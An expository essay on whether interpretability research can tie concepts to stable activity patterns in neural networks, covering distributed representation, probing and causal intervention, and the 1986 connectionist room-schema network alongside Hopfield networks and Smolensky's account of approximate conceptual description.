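# Whether interpretability can attribute concepts to stable activity patterns in neural networks

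## Activity patterns, representations and concepts in neural networks

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the inside of trained neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. Training sets the numbers inside a network, but nobody writes down what those numbers stand for, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Much of this work involves matching patterns of activity with human concepts. In the 1980s, before the field had its present name, connectionists (psychologists and computer scientists who modelled thinking with networks of simple units) described the activity of their models in terms of rooms, words and animals. Researchers now do something similar with large language models.

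Suppose a researcher runs thousands of passages through a language model and finds a pattern of activity that appears when a passage deals with a kitchen and hardly ever otherwise. The researcher labels the pattern "kitchen". That label could equally express any of three claims, each needing more evidence than the one before. The first is only that the pattern occurs when passages deal with kitchens. The second is that the pattern stands for kitchens inside the model, which relies on it when it writes about them. The third is that the model has the concept of a kitchen and would cope with kitchens unlike any in its training text.

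### Units, weights and activation space

A neural network consists of units, each holding a number called its activation. Weighted connections join the units, and the weights may be positive or negative. To update a unit, the network multiplies the activation of each sending unit by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Units are usually arranged in layers, with input units that take in the data, output units that hold the result, and hidden units in between.

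In a small example network, three input units are set to 1 if a text mentions an oven, a table or a desk, respectively, and to 0 otherwise. They feed into three hidden units, A, B and C, whose activation function turns negative sums into zero.

| Hidden unit | Weight from oven | Weight from table | Weight from desk | Text with oven and table | Text with oven only | Text with table and desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
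| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Each of the last three columns is an activation pattern, a list of numbers showing how active each unit is at a given moment. With three units, each pattern is a point in a three-dimensional activation space. A layer with four thousand units has a four-thousand-dimensional space. The closer two points are, the more similar their patterns. The two oven texts are 0.33 apart, while the first oven text is 1.42 from the desk text. A direction in the space also separates the oven texts from the desk text, since subtracting B from A gives 0.8 for both oven texts and −1.2 for the desk text.

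A text that mentions both an oven and a desk has the pattern (0.3, 0.3, 0.5), which scores 0 on A minus B and lies somewhat nearer to the oven texts than to the other. The geometry does not determine whether this is still the "kitchen" pattern, so the researcher either draws a boundary or looks at what the rest of the network does with the pattern.

A neural network's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activations change with every input. What the network has learned therefore lies in its weights, as Rogers and McClelland (2014) stress in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, their review of the connectionist programme. When a pattern is inactive, the network stores only the weights that let it produce the pattern again, not the pattern itself.

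### Local and distributed representation

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic account of how activity patterns can stand for things. In a local representation, each unit stands for one thing, whereas in a distributed representation, a pattern over many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. With three on-off units, a local scheme for rooms might be kitchen (1, 0, 0), office (0, 1, 0) and bathroom (0, 0, 1). A distributed scheme might be kitchen (1, 1, 0), office (0, 1, 1) and bathroom (1, 0, 1). Each unit is then on for two of the rooms, so knowing that one unit is on isn't enough to identify the room.

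Distributed schemes can represent more concepts, since three on-off units have eight possible patterns. But different combinations of concepts can produce the same pattern when superimposed. Kitchen and office together give (1, 1, 1), and so do kitchen and bathroom. Hinton and his co-authors proposed using separate groups of units for separate roles. In "chimpanzees like onions", one group would carry the pattern for chimpanzees, as the one who likes, and another the pattern for onions, as what is liked.

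Their main argument for distributed patterns was that generalisation happens automatically. A network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights from the units active for chimpanzees. Gorillas have a similar pattern, so the change affects them too. Suppose a new output unit in the three-unit network learns from the text with oven and table by adding a tenth of each sending unit's activation to the weight from that unit. The output then rises by 0.118 for that text, by 0.09 for the text with only an oven, and by 0.042 for the text with the desk. Whether this generalisation helps depends on whether the similarity between the patterns matches a similarity in the world that is relevant to the fact being learned.

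Training tends to produce distributed patterns even when no one designs them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, represented consonants and vowels with two characteristic patterns across all its hidden units, rather than with a separate unit for each. In language models, too, single units often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this as a reason researchers have moved from single units to features, which are structures in activation space, usually directions, that predict a property and affect what the model does.

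### Networks that settle and networks that run once

The connectionists often used "stable pattern" to mean a pattern of activation that a recurrent network settles into and that further updates don't change. In a recurrent network, connections run in loops, so a unit's activation can come back to influence it. For example, a network might have three units, for oven, sink and desk. Oven and sink are connected to each other with a weight of +1, and each is connected to desk with a weight of −1. A unit comes on if its sum is above zero and goes off otherwise. The input holds oven on, and at the start desk is on and sink is off. Desk receives −1 and goes off. Sink then receives +1 and comes on. The next round of updates changes nothing, so the pattern with oven and sink on and desk off is stable.

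The result contains a sink that was not in the input. Hinton and colleagues saw this as a model of memory, in which a partial description starts the process and the interactions between units fill in the rest. The state the network settles into is an attractor, a state to which the network returns from nearby states under its own dynamics. The 1986 room network, discussed in the next section, worked this way. But a network with loops does not necessarily settle. Rogers and McClelland note that Jeff Elman's language networks, which carried a copy of their hidden activity from each word to the next, updated their activations only once for each input.

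Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, do not settle either. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. This list is the residual stream. Each layer has two components that read from the stream and add their results to it. The attention module brings in information from other positions, in a language model the earlier ones, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as

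h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the stream after layer *l*. The stream at any depth is thus the starting list for the token plus everything that the layers so far have added. If an early layer adds a "kitchen" direction, that direction stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Nor does anything in the stream's arithmetic favour the axes of single units, so the direction may point anywhere.

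A transformer passes each token through its layers once, then predicts the next token. It adds the new token to the text and processes that in turn, but it does not run the same layers repeatedly until the activations stop changing. A pattern in a transformer can be stable in the sense that it recurs across many inputs about kitchens. That recurrence gives no reason to think the model would return to the pattern after a disturbance, which is what stability means for an attractor.

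### Correlation, representation, concept

Whichever kind of network the researcher studies, correlation is the easiest claim to establish. The pattern carries information about kitchens if seeing it makes one less uncertain whether the text concerns a kitchen. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. If half of all passages are about kitchens and the pattern appears in exactly those passages, knowing whether the pattern is present cuts the uncertainty from one bit to zero, so the pattern carries one bit of information about kitchens.

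That correlation is as strong as a correlation can be, but it does not determine what the pattern represents. In the same passages, the pattern may carry almost as much information about cooking, or about the word "oven". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of how several sciences talk about representation, add that if correlation alone determined what a pattern represents, the pattern could never misrepresent anything. They discuss a brain area that responds to faces, and suppose that it responds identically to electrical outlets that look like faces. By correlation alone, its activity means "face or face-like object", so its response to an outlet is correct. Calling that response an error requires some reason to say that the activity is there to indicate faces. The same problem arises if the kitchen pattern appears for a chemistry laboratory with sinks,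 burners and worktops.

Many accounts of representation hold that what a state represents depends on how it is used. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink that the printer had in stock, but its owner navigates using only the information about the streets. Yetman proposes that an internal state represents a thing if it carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. These conditions are meant to be jointly sufficient, but Yetman does not insist that all four are necessary. They do not require the behaviour to succeed, since someone who reliably gets lost by always holding the map the wrong way round still has a map.

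Researchers can test the kitchen pattern by intervening on it. If they suppress it, the model should stop mentioning kettles and worktops in its continuations, and if they add it to a neutral passage, the model should start mentioning them. The pattern's effects also make sense of error. If the pattern appears for the laboratory and the model then describes someone making lunch there, the pattern has had an effect that suits a kitchen, and researchers can trace the mistake to it.

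Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activation patterns, and treat its success as evidence that the network represents the property. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a convenient format, but not whether anything downstream depends on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments in which probes reliably recovered linguistic properties that the models could not use for their task. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish "usable" information from "used" information.

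Having a concept requires still more, though philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some take them to be abilities. On this view, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead treats concepts as mental representations that can recombine in deliberate thought. It adds that sorting things is not enough for having a concept, since English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/ without needing a concept of either. Interpretability researchers often use the word differently again. Barez and colleagues treat a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, so a concept is what a feature represents rather than an ability of the model.

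A concept is, roughly, an ability to sort, infer and combine that carries over to new cases; a later section covers the philosophical criteria. A model with the concept of a kitchen could classify a ship's galley as a kitchen, infer that it probably contains food but no photocopier, and make sense of a kitchen with no sink. A model might use an activity pattern in every test on ordinary domestic scenes and still be unable to do any of these things. Yetman argues that language models have representations but leaves open whether these are concepts.

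### What a label predicts

These distinctions affect whether a labelled pattern lets anyone predict what a model will do in a new situation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives a toy example in which a model translating "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose a gender. In its training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and one neuron causes the model to use the masculine form. That neuron could be labelled "doctor" or "male", and both labels lead to the same predictions on the training data. The predictions differ when the text makes clear that the doctor is a woman, because a "doctor" neuron would still push towards the masculine form and a "male" neuron would not. Only a "doctor" neuron would show that the model infers gender from profession, so an auditor who checked for bias using only sentences like those in the training data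 could reach the wrong conclusion.

There is some evidence that knowing which internal activity a network uses helps predict its behavior. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct on inputs unlike those they had started from. In one of their five tasks, the model judges whether an item's price falls between two bounds, and the unfamiliar version might replace the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their best method copies the internal activity that carries the key intermediate results for the new question into the model's runs on familiar questions. If the model then gives the same answer as it did to the new question, the method predicts that this answer is right.

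The researchers scored each method by how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones. On familiar inputs, methods built on causally relevant activity did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs they outperformed it, and the copying method beat earlier approaches by 13.84 per cent on average. These results support testing whether a model uses an activity pattern, rather than only looking for correlations. They are weaker evidence about concepts, because the price task has an exact rule that specifies which intermediate results to look for. Nobody has such a rule for what makes a room a kitchen, so a researcher testing that label must first decide which galleys, camp stoves and laboratories it should cover.

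## Schemata as stable states: the room network of 1986

The psychologists and computer scientists who studied everyday knowledge in the 1970s thought of it in terms of schemata. A schema is an organised body of knowledge about a kind of thing or situation, with typical parts and default values, rather than a rule that defines it. Someone who hears that a friend is cooking in the kitchen assumes that the room has a sink and a cupboard, though nobody has mentioned either, because the kitchen schema supplies both as defaults. The schema also has variables, such as the size of the room, whose values differ from one kitchen to the next.

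The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett used the word "schema" in 1932 for the organised past experience that shapes what people remember, but most experimental psychologists found it too vague to work with. In the mid-1970s, researchers returned to the idea and tried to make it precise enough to program. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed "frames" in 1975, which were data structures with slots for the parts of a situation and a default value for each slot. He complained that the pieces most theories used to explain thought were "too minute, local, and unstructured" to account for common sense. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's "scripts" of 1977 were similar structures for sequences of events, such as ordering, eating and paying in a restaurant. The psychologist David Rumelhart first tried writing schemata as grammatical rules, which handled variables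 and defaults poorly, and then as computer procedures, which were too unwieldy to build.

Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues (1986), in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, concluded that all these structures were too rigid. (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, their name for the connectionist approach.) Whoever writes a frame has to decide in advance which features of a kitchen are fixed, which vary, and which don't belong to the frame. Defaults are harder because they depend on one another. A bedroom is medium-sized by default, but a bedroom with a sofa in it is probably large, and a large bedroom is more likely to have a fireplace. Rumelhart and Andrew Ortony had proposed in 1977 that filling one slot of a schema should shift the defaults of the others, but nobody had managed to build this into a working model. With 40 yes-or-no features there are 780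 pairs and 9,880 triples, any of which might need its own entry.

### Constraint satisfaction

Their alternative was a network in which each unit stands for a hypothesis, for instance that the room has an oven, and each connection stands for a constraint between two hypotheses. The weight between two units is positive if the things they stand for usually occur together, like ovens and sinks, and negative if they rarely do, like ovens and desks. The more reliable the regularity, the larger the weight. Outside evidence enters as an extra input to a unit, and each unit also has a bias, a constant input that reflects how common the thing is in general. The network can violate some constraints to satisfy others that carry more weight.

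To update unit *i*, the network first computes its net input:

netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + inputᵢ + biasᵢ

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit *j*, between 0 and 1, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between units *i* and *j*. If the net input is positive, the activation rises by netᵢ(1 − aᵢ). If it is negative, the activation changes by netᵢaᵢ, moving towards 0. The network then updates another randomly chosen unit in the same way.

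Goodness measures how well a whole activation pattern satisfies the constraints. *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems*, a chapter of a later handbook for people running these models, defines it as

G = Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + Σᵢ inputᵢaᵢ + Σᵢ biasᵢaᵢ

The first sum counts each pair of units once. A pair of active units raises the goodness G if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. In the previous section's network of oven, sink and desk, the starting pattern with oven and desk on has a goodness of −1. Goodness rises to 0 when desk goes off and to 1 when sink comes on. The only other pattern with oven on has all three units on, and its goodness is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the network stopped at the pattern with the highest goodness of those with oven on.

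This was no coincidence. The terms of G that contain aᵢ add up to aᵢ times the net input of unit *i*, so while the other units stay as they are,

∂G/∂aᵢ = netᵢ

Raising a unit's activation when its net input is positive raises G, and so does lowering it when its net input is negative. Although each unit responds only to its own net input, every update either raises G for the whole network or leaves the network unchanged.

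The argument assumes that the other units don't change, so the network updates one unit at a time. Suppose two units each have a bias of 0.5, with a weight of −2 between them, and both are off. Each has a net input of 0.5. If both turn on at once, goodness falls from 0 to −1. Each unit then has a net input of −1.5, so both turn off again, and the cycle repeats forever. If one turns on first, the other's net input drops to −1.5 and it stays off, leaving the network at a goodness of 0.5.

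The general result comes from Hopfield (1982), *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, which studied networks of on-off units. Hopfield used a quantity he called energy, which is goodness with its sign reversed. If the weights are symmetric, meaning that the weight from *i* to *j* equals the weight from *j* to *i*, no update can raise the energy. The units have only a finite number of possible patterns, so the network must eventually reach one that no further update changes. Hopfield (1984), *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, extended the approach to units with intermediate activations, like those in the room network.

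Symmetry matters because a unit's net input depends only on its incoming weights, while goodness also depends on its outgoing weights. Suppose unit A has a positive bias and excites unit B, which strongly inhibits A. A comes on and turns B on. B then turns A off, B goes off because A no longer excites it, and A comes on again. Since the network keeps returning to the same states, goodness cannot rise at every step. But when Hopfield ran 30 units with random asymmetric weights, the most common outcome was still a stable pattern, though the network sometimes cycled or wandered among a few similar patterns.

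A stable pattern need not stand for anything. In another simulation, Hopfield set the weights of a 30-unit network to store five patterns, using a method that also stored their opposites. When he started the network from random patterns, about 85 per cent of runs ended in a stored pattern, 5 per cent ended very near one, and the remaining 10 per cent ended in stable patterns with no obvious meaning. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews the use of the same mathematics in models of cell differentiation and molecular self-assembly. A molecular structure can be stable without representing anything, so we need some further reason to call a stable pattern a kitchen.

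### The Necker cube

A Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that people can see as facing either left or right. Rumelhart and his co-authors modelled it with a 16-unit network. The drawing has eight vertices, and each vertex has two units, one for its place in the left-facing cube and one for its place in the right-facing cube. The lower left vertex, for example, is either a front corner or a back corner. The eight units for each reading form a subnetwork in which each unit excites its three neighbours. Each unit also inhibits two units in the other subnetwork, one that stands for the other reading of the same vertex and one that assigns the same corner of the cube to a different vertex.

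The handbook's version has excitatory weights of 0.4, inhibitory weights of −0.6 and a bias of 0.2 for every unit. If one subnetwork is fully on and the other is off, the twelve edges of the cube contribute 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 and the biases of the eight active units contribute 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, for a goodness of 6.4. The network usually reaches such a state when it starts with every unit off. The first unit to come on excites its neighbours and inhibits competing units, and this effect builds until one subnetwork is fully on and the other is off. Sixteen on-off units have 65,536 possible patterns, but Rumelhart and colleagues found that, with weak input, their network only ever settled into the two that represent a proper cube.

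With strong input, the network occasionally ended in a third pattern, an "impossible" cube with two front faces, in which four units are on in each subnetwork. The numbers from the handbook show why the network can get stuck there. Eight edges link active units, so goodness is 8 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.2 = 4.8, well short of 6.4. But each active unit has two active neighbours and a net input of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, which keeps it on. Each inactive unit has one active neighbour and two active rivals, so its net input is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1.2 = −0.6, which keeps it off. Changing any single unit would lower goodness, even though changing all the units of one half at once would raise it. The pattern is therefore a local maximum, and updating can stop at one without reaching the highest goodness possible.

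According to *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems*, such mixtures arise when units with no direct connection come on early in both subnetworks and each activates units that support it before the two groups interact. Strong input presumably makes this more likely by switching units on before competing units have much effect. The handbook also describes stable patterns with six units on in one subnetwork and two in the other, again with a goodness of 4.8, so the 1986 count of three outcomes depended on the settings. One remedy is to make the updates partly random at first, so that the network sometimes moves down from a low peak in goodness and reaches a higher one.

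Each unit in the impossible cube has a known meaning, and the pattern is stable, but it matches no ordinary cube. Input can also remove the ambiguity. When the units for the left-facing cube get more input than the others, as they might if someone shaded that cube's front face, the landscape has only one main peak.

### Weights for forty descriptors

The room network applies the same method to 40 descriptors of rooms. Most are objects, such as an oven, a desk, a bathtub or an ashtray. A few are parts of the building, such as walls and windows, and five give the size of the room, from very small to very large. Rumelhart and his co-authors asked two people to imagine an office and judge whether each descriptor was true of it. They did the same for a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom, then repeated the cycle until they had 16 descriptions of each type of room, or 80 in all. They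 did not regard this as a formal experiment, and they altered the data slightly "in order to emphasize certain points", without listing the alterations.

A learning procedure could in principle have adjusted the weights as it went through the 80 descriptions. The researchers instead set them with a formula:

wᵢⱼ = −ln { [P(xᵢ = 0, xⱼ = 1) × P(xᵢ = 1, xⱼ = 0)] / [P(xᵢ = 1, xⱼ = 1) × P(xᵢ = 0, xⱼ = 0)] }

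biasᵢ = −ln [P(xᵢ = 0) / P(xᵢ = 1)]

Here xᵢ is 1 if descriptor *i* is true of a room and 0 if it isn't, and P is the proportion of rooms with that combination. Suppose that two descriptors are both present in 40 per cent of rooms, both absent in 40 per cent, and each present alone in 10 per cent. The weight between them is

w = −ln [(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.4)] = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

Among rooms with the first descriptor, the odds of finding the second are four to one in favour. Among rooms without it, they are four to one against. The first descriptor multiplies the odds of the second by 16, and the weight is the natural logarithm of 16, about 2.77. The weight would be −2.77 if the first descriptor divided the odds by 16 instead, and 0 if the two were independent. Both biases are 0 because each descriptor is present in half the rooms. A descriptor present in every kitchen and no other room is present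 in a fifth of the rooms. Its bias is −ln 4, about −1.39, so its unit stays off unless it gets enough positive input from other units.

Some combinations never occurred in the 80 descriptions, and the formula would give these infinite weights, so Rumelhart and colleagues assumed that every event has a probability of at least 0.00001. If two descriptors always occur together, in a fifth of the rooms, this minimum makes the weight between them about 21. A minimum of 0.001 would have made it about 12. The strongest constraints in the network therefore depend partly on this choice as well as on the data.

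The network has no unit for "kitchen". The formula uses only how often pairs of descriptors occur together, not which type of room each description belonged to. But the room types still shaped the data, because the descriptions came in five equal batches, one for each type. A survey of real homes, which include utility rooms and kitchens that open onto living rooms, might have produced less distinct groups.

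### Five rooms from one clue

The researchers ran the network by clamping two units, holding them at 1 while the rest settled. One was always "ceiling", to indicate that the subject was a room, and the other was the clue. When they clamped "oven", the unit for a coffee cup came on first, though only weakly, followed by those for a sink and refrigerator, then a small room, then a toaster and coffeepot. The network also switched on the units for a stove, cupboard, walls, window, drapes, clock and telephone, so the final pattern had 15 active units. Four other clues each produced a different room.

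| Clue clamped with "ceiling" | Room type of the stable pattern | Default size |
|---|---|---|
| Oven | Kitchen | Small |
| Desk | Office | Large |
| Bathtub | Bathroom | Very small |
| Sofa | Living room | Very large |
| Bed | Bedroom | Medium |

Forty on-off units can form about 1.1 trillion patterns, but the network ended in one of these five stable patterns whichever single descriptor the researchers clamped besides "ceiling". Rumelhart and colleagues took each stable pattern to correspond roughly to an instantiated schema, which is a schema applied to a particular case. The kitchen pattern, for instance, represents the default kitchen, which is what one would expect knowing only that a room has an oven.

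The network recovers five room types from data on five room types, which is a modest result in itself. A table of five typical rooms, with a rule for picking the one that best matches the clue, could do the same. The stronger evidence for the network is how it handles combinations of clues and the relations between rooms.

### Defaults, slots and parts

If each activation pattern is a point and its goodness is a height, the stable patterns are the peaks of a landscape. A 40-dimensional landscape can't be drawn, so the researchers took three peaks at a time and plotted goodness on the plane that passes through them. They found a higher ridge between bedroom and office than between either of those and kitchen. Bedroom, office and living room are three peaks on a single high plateau. Goodness falls well below zero between kitchen, bedroom and bathroom. Since goodness is zero when every unit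 is off, a mixture of those three rooms satisfies the constraints less well than a blank pattern. The landscape therefore shows which kinds of room blend easily, which five separate frames would not.

A clue restricts which peaks the network can reach. With "bed" clamped, a dip separates the starting point from the kitchen peak. Updating never takes the network downhill, so it climbs to the bedroom peak. With "oven" clamped, the dip is on the bedroom side, so the network climbs to the kitchen peak.

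The settling process fills in defaults, so this network needs no separate mechanism for them. A slot is a set of units that inhibit one another, so that only one can stay active. The five size units form a slot, and each type of room has its own default size. The researchers suggested that in a more realistic network, "television" would also be a set of units, and its pattern could differ between a small bedroom television and a large living-room one.

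The network's default values change with the rest of the pattern, unlike the fixed defaults of a frame. When the researchers clamped both "bed" and "sofa", the network settled into a large room that also had an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. This matched none of the five standard rooms, and they described it as a large, fancy bedroom. Its size was between those of the default bedroom (medium) and the default living room (very large). Size in turn affects the other descriptors, since setting a bedroom's size to large is enough to add a fireplace.

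In 1977, Rumelhart and Ortony had asked for this kind of dependence between slots. Here the weights between pairs of descriptors produced it, without any entry for bedrooms with sofas. But the evidence is thin, because it is a single example from data that the researchers had adjusted to bring out their points, and they had no independent standard for the right answer. Many people would assume that a room with a bed and a sofa was a one-room flat, which might well be small and have a sink in the corner. Nobody had described such a flat for the data, so the network had little chance of producing one.

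Schemata can also contain smaller schemata. Windows and drapes nearly always occur together in the data, and the default office has neither. Suppose, to use round numbers, that the rest of the office pattern gives each of these two units a net input of −1.5, and that the weight between them is the 2.77 computed earlier. Adding either one alone changes goodness by −1.5, while adding both changes it by −1.5 − 1.5 + 2.77 = −0.23. Once both are on, each has a net input of 1.27 and stays on. The landscape therefore has two peaks close together, one for an office without a window and a slightly lower one for an office with a window and drapes. The plot of the actual network has the same shape. The researchers treated the pair as a small schema whose parts are present or absent together in many kinds of room. Because of this second office peak, the count of five stable patterns holds only for runs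 that start from a single clue.

The strength of the connections determines how rigid a schema is. Where units depend strongly on one another, the peak is sharp, and activating part of the pattern activates the rest. Where the connections are weaker, the peak is rounded, and the network moves easily between variants. Whether a clock is an essential or an optional part of a kitchen therefore becomes a matter of degree.

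The network has one unit for each kind of object, so it can't represent a living room with two chairs. The chapter proposes giving a larger network several groups of units, each able to represent a chair in a different role. Balkenius (1993), in *Neural Mechanisms for Self-Organization of Emergent Schemata, Dynamical Schema Processing*, found this kind of solution unconvincing. The designer has to guess how many roles a situation might need, and for a long text the list of roles soon becomes absurd. It is also unclear how something the network learns about one role would carry over to another, since each role has separate units.

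Balkenius thought the other main weakness of connectionist schemata was in handling sequences of events, which scripts were designed to represent. The 1986 chapter offers a partial answer by treating a sequence as a chain of stable patterns, in which each pattern leads to an action that changes the input for the next. The researchers demonstrated this with two networks that played noughts and crosses against each other, settling once for each move. But those networks had built-in detectors for lines of pieces, and the demonstration did not show how a network would learn the order of events in a restaurant.

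### What the network stores

The researchers held that schemata correspond most closely to coalitions of units that tend to activate one another and to inhibit the same other units. This differs slightly from the natural reading, in which the kitchen schema is the stable pattern of 15 active units. They treated a stable pattern as an arrangement of several overlapping coalitions. A coalition has no exact boundary. The telephone is on in the default kitchen, but it belongs there less firmly than the oven does because telephones are also common in offices and living rooms.

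The chapter concludes that schemata "are not 'things.'" On this view, a schema forms when an input evokes it and lasts only as long as the pattern does. The chapter treats descriptions in terms of schemata as approximations to a more exact account in terms of units and weights, an idea that Paul Smolensky, one of the four authors, developed further. The chapter also argues that a network that learns from experience needs no separate step to create a kitchen schema, because it only adjusts its weights, and behaviour that fits such a schema may emerge gradually. The room network does not test this claim about learning, since its weights came from a formula.

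The room network does illustrate the earlier point that a network stores weights, not patterns. Between runs, when no unit is active, it consists of 40 biases and 780 weights, one for each pair of descriptors. The weight between sink and cupboard, for example, has an effect whenever both units are active, whatever the room. The 1986 paper states that "nothing stored corresponds very closely to a schema."

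## Approximate description: are schemata really in the network?

If nothing stored in the room network corresponds closely to a schema, it isn't obvious what is true in the claim that the network has a kitchen schema. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Paul Smolensky answered that the claim is approximately true, much as Newton's laws are. He aimed to state this position clearly rather than to prove it, and he thought a serious test was probably at least a decade away.

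### Two levels of description

Smolensky distinguished two levels for describing a network. The conceptual level uses the concepts that people consciously apply to a task, such as "kitchen", or the words "go" and "went". The subconceptual level uses the activations of single units and the weights between them. For example, a 1986 network that turned English verbs into the past tense represented "go" as a large pattern over units for fine details of pronunciation, including "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". People don't consciously think about such details when they say "went". The subconceptual level is still more abstract than a description of brain cells, because units leave out much of what neurons do.

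The argument starts from the premise that exact laws hold among the units. The room network's update rule is one example.

Smolensky's other premise is that concepts correspond to distributed patterns, and that a single unit does not have the meaning of an ordinary word. He reasoned that a conventional program can get the complexity of thought from complicated operations on symbols with simple meanings, but a unit can do little more than add up its inputs and pass on the result. If each unit also had the meaning of a word, the network might model how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

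He concluded that a complete, formal and precise account of intuitive processing is generally feasible only at the subconceptual level. A description in terms of concepts has to be incomplete, informal or idealised.

This conclusion also assumes that the network is nonlinear. Suppose the patterns for "kitchen" and "smoke" each send 0.6 to a later unit. In a linear network their effects add up to 1.2, and a law about kitchens and smoke can be exact. Smolensky notes that this is true of linear networks in general. But if the unit responds only to inputs above 1, the patterns affect it only when they occur together. One could add a special rule for this pair, but patterns can also be partly active or overlap, so the list of special rules would soon become unmanageable.

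The conclusion applies to intuitive processing, such as fluent speech, but not to the deliberate use of rules. In *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, Smolensky (1987) explains that a network that can process language could store a rule as a pattern, retrieve it when the situation matches its condition, and carry it out. A conceptual description would approximate this process well. With practice, the weights come to produce the right output directly, before the pattern for the rule has time to form, so the conceptual description becomes only a rough approximation.

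Smolensky compared the two levels to classical and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict the path of a billiard ball very well, although in quantum theory there are no perfectly rigid bodies with exact positions and speeds. Quantum theory also explains why Newton's laws work for billiard balls and fail for electrons. A computer program, by contrast, describes the machine's behaviour exactly if the machine works properly, so nobody needs the underlying machine code to predict the output.

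### The circuit model

In 1984, Mary Riley and Smolensky described a network that shows how an exact law can emerge from inexact constraints. It answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if one resistance increases. One group of units records whether the current, each voltage and each resistance has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each unit in a second group, called a knowledge atom, stands for one combination of changes that the laws of circuits allow.

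Under Ohm's law, for instance, the voltage across a resistor equals the current times the resistance. Each quantity can rise, fall or stay the same, which gives 27 combinations, and the law allows 13 of them. If the resistance stays the same and the current falls, the voltage must fall too. Ohm's law is spread over many knowledge atoms, so no single unit contains all of it. Connections run both ways between an atom and the changes in its combination, so each supports the other. Updating is partly random at first, and the randomness gradually disappears. Goodness, which Smolensky calls harmony, is highest for states that satisfy all the laws.

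Suppose the circuit is a battery with two resistors in series. Five laws apply: Ohm's law for each resistor and for the whole circuit, and the rules that the two voltages add up to the total voltage and the two resistances add up to the total resistance.

| Kind of problem | Given facts | States with the highest goodness |
|---|---|---|
| Well-posed | Battery voltage and first resistance unchanged, second resistance up | Only one: current down, first voltage down, second voltage up |
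| Incomplete | Battery voltage unchanged, current down | Several: either resistance may have risen, or both |
| Inconsistent | Battery voltage and first resistance unchanged, current down, first voltage up | States that break only Ohm's law for the first resistor: second resistance up, second voltage down |

On a well-posed problem with unlimited time, the network provably reaches the right answer, as if someone had written the laws into it. With less time, it is more likely to stop at a wrong one. On an incomplete problem, it settles into one of the possible answers. On an inconsistent problem, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, whereas in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Smolensky writes that the system "can violate Ohm's Law if it has to", but it does so only when it has to.

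The network's units change their values hundreds of times, but groups of them settle into parts of the answer in essentially the same order as a program that applies the laws one by one. Ohm's law therefore describes the network's behavior under ideal conditions, while the constraints between units describe how the network produces that behavior and what happens when conditions are not ideal.

The circuit model is better evidence for approximate laws than for the premise about meaning. Its units stand for facts such as "the current has gone up", which physics students consciously think about. The room network has the same limitation, since it has a unit for ovens. The circuit model's designers also built in the knowledge of circuits, so it doesn't show that a network would learn to behave this way.

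### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

Patterns for concepts may also vary with their context. In a debate in 1984, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee". Smolensky imagined units for features such as hot liquid, a burnt smell, an upright container with a handle, and brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtraction removes the container and its handle, but it leaves coffee as it appears in a cup, including the contact with porcelain, which is a feature of the coffee and cup together rather than of either alone.

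Starting from "can with coffee" or "tree with coffee" gives something else. Smolensky did not list the features for these cases, but they might look like this:

| Feature left after subtraction | Cup | Can | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 1 | 0 |
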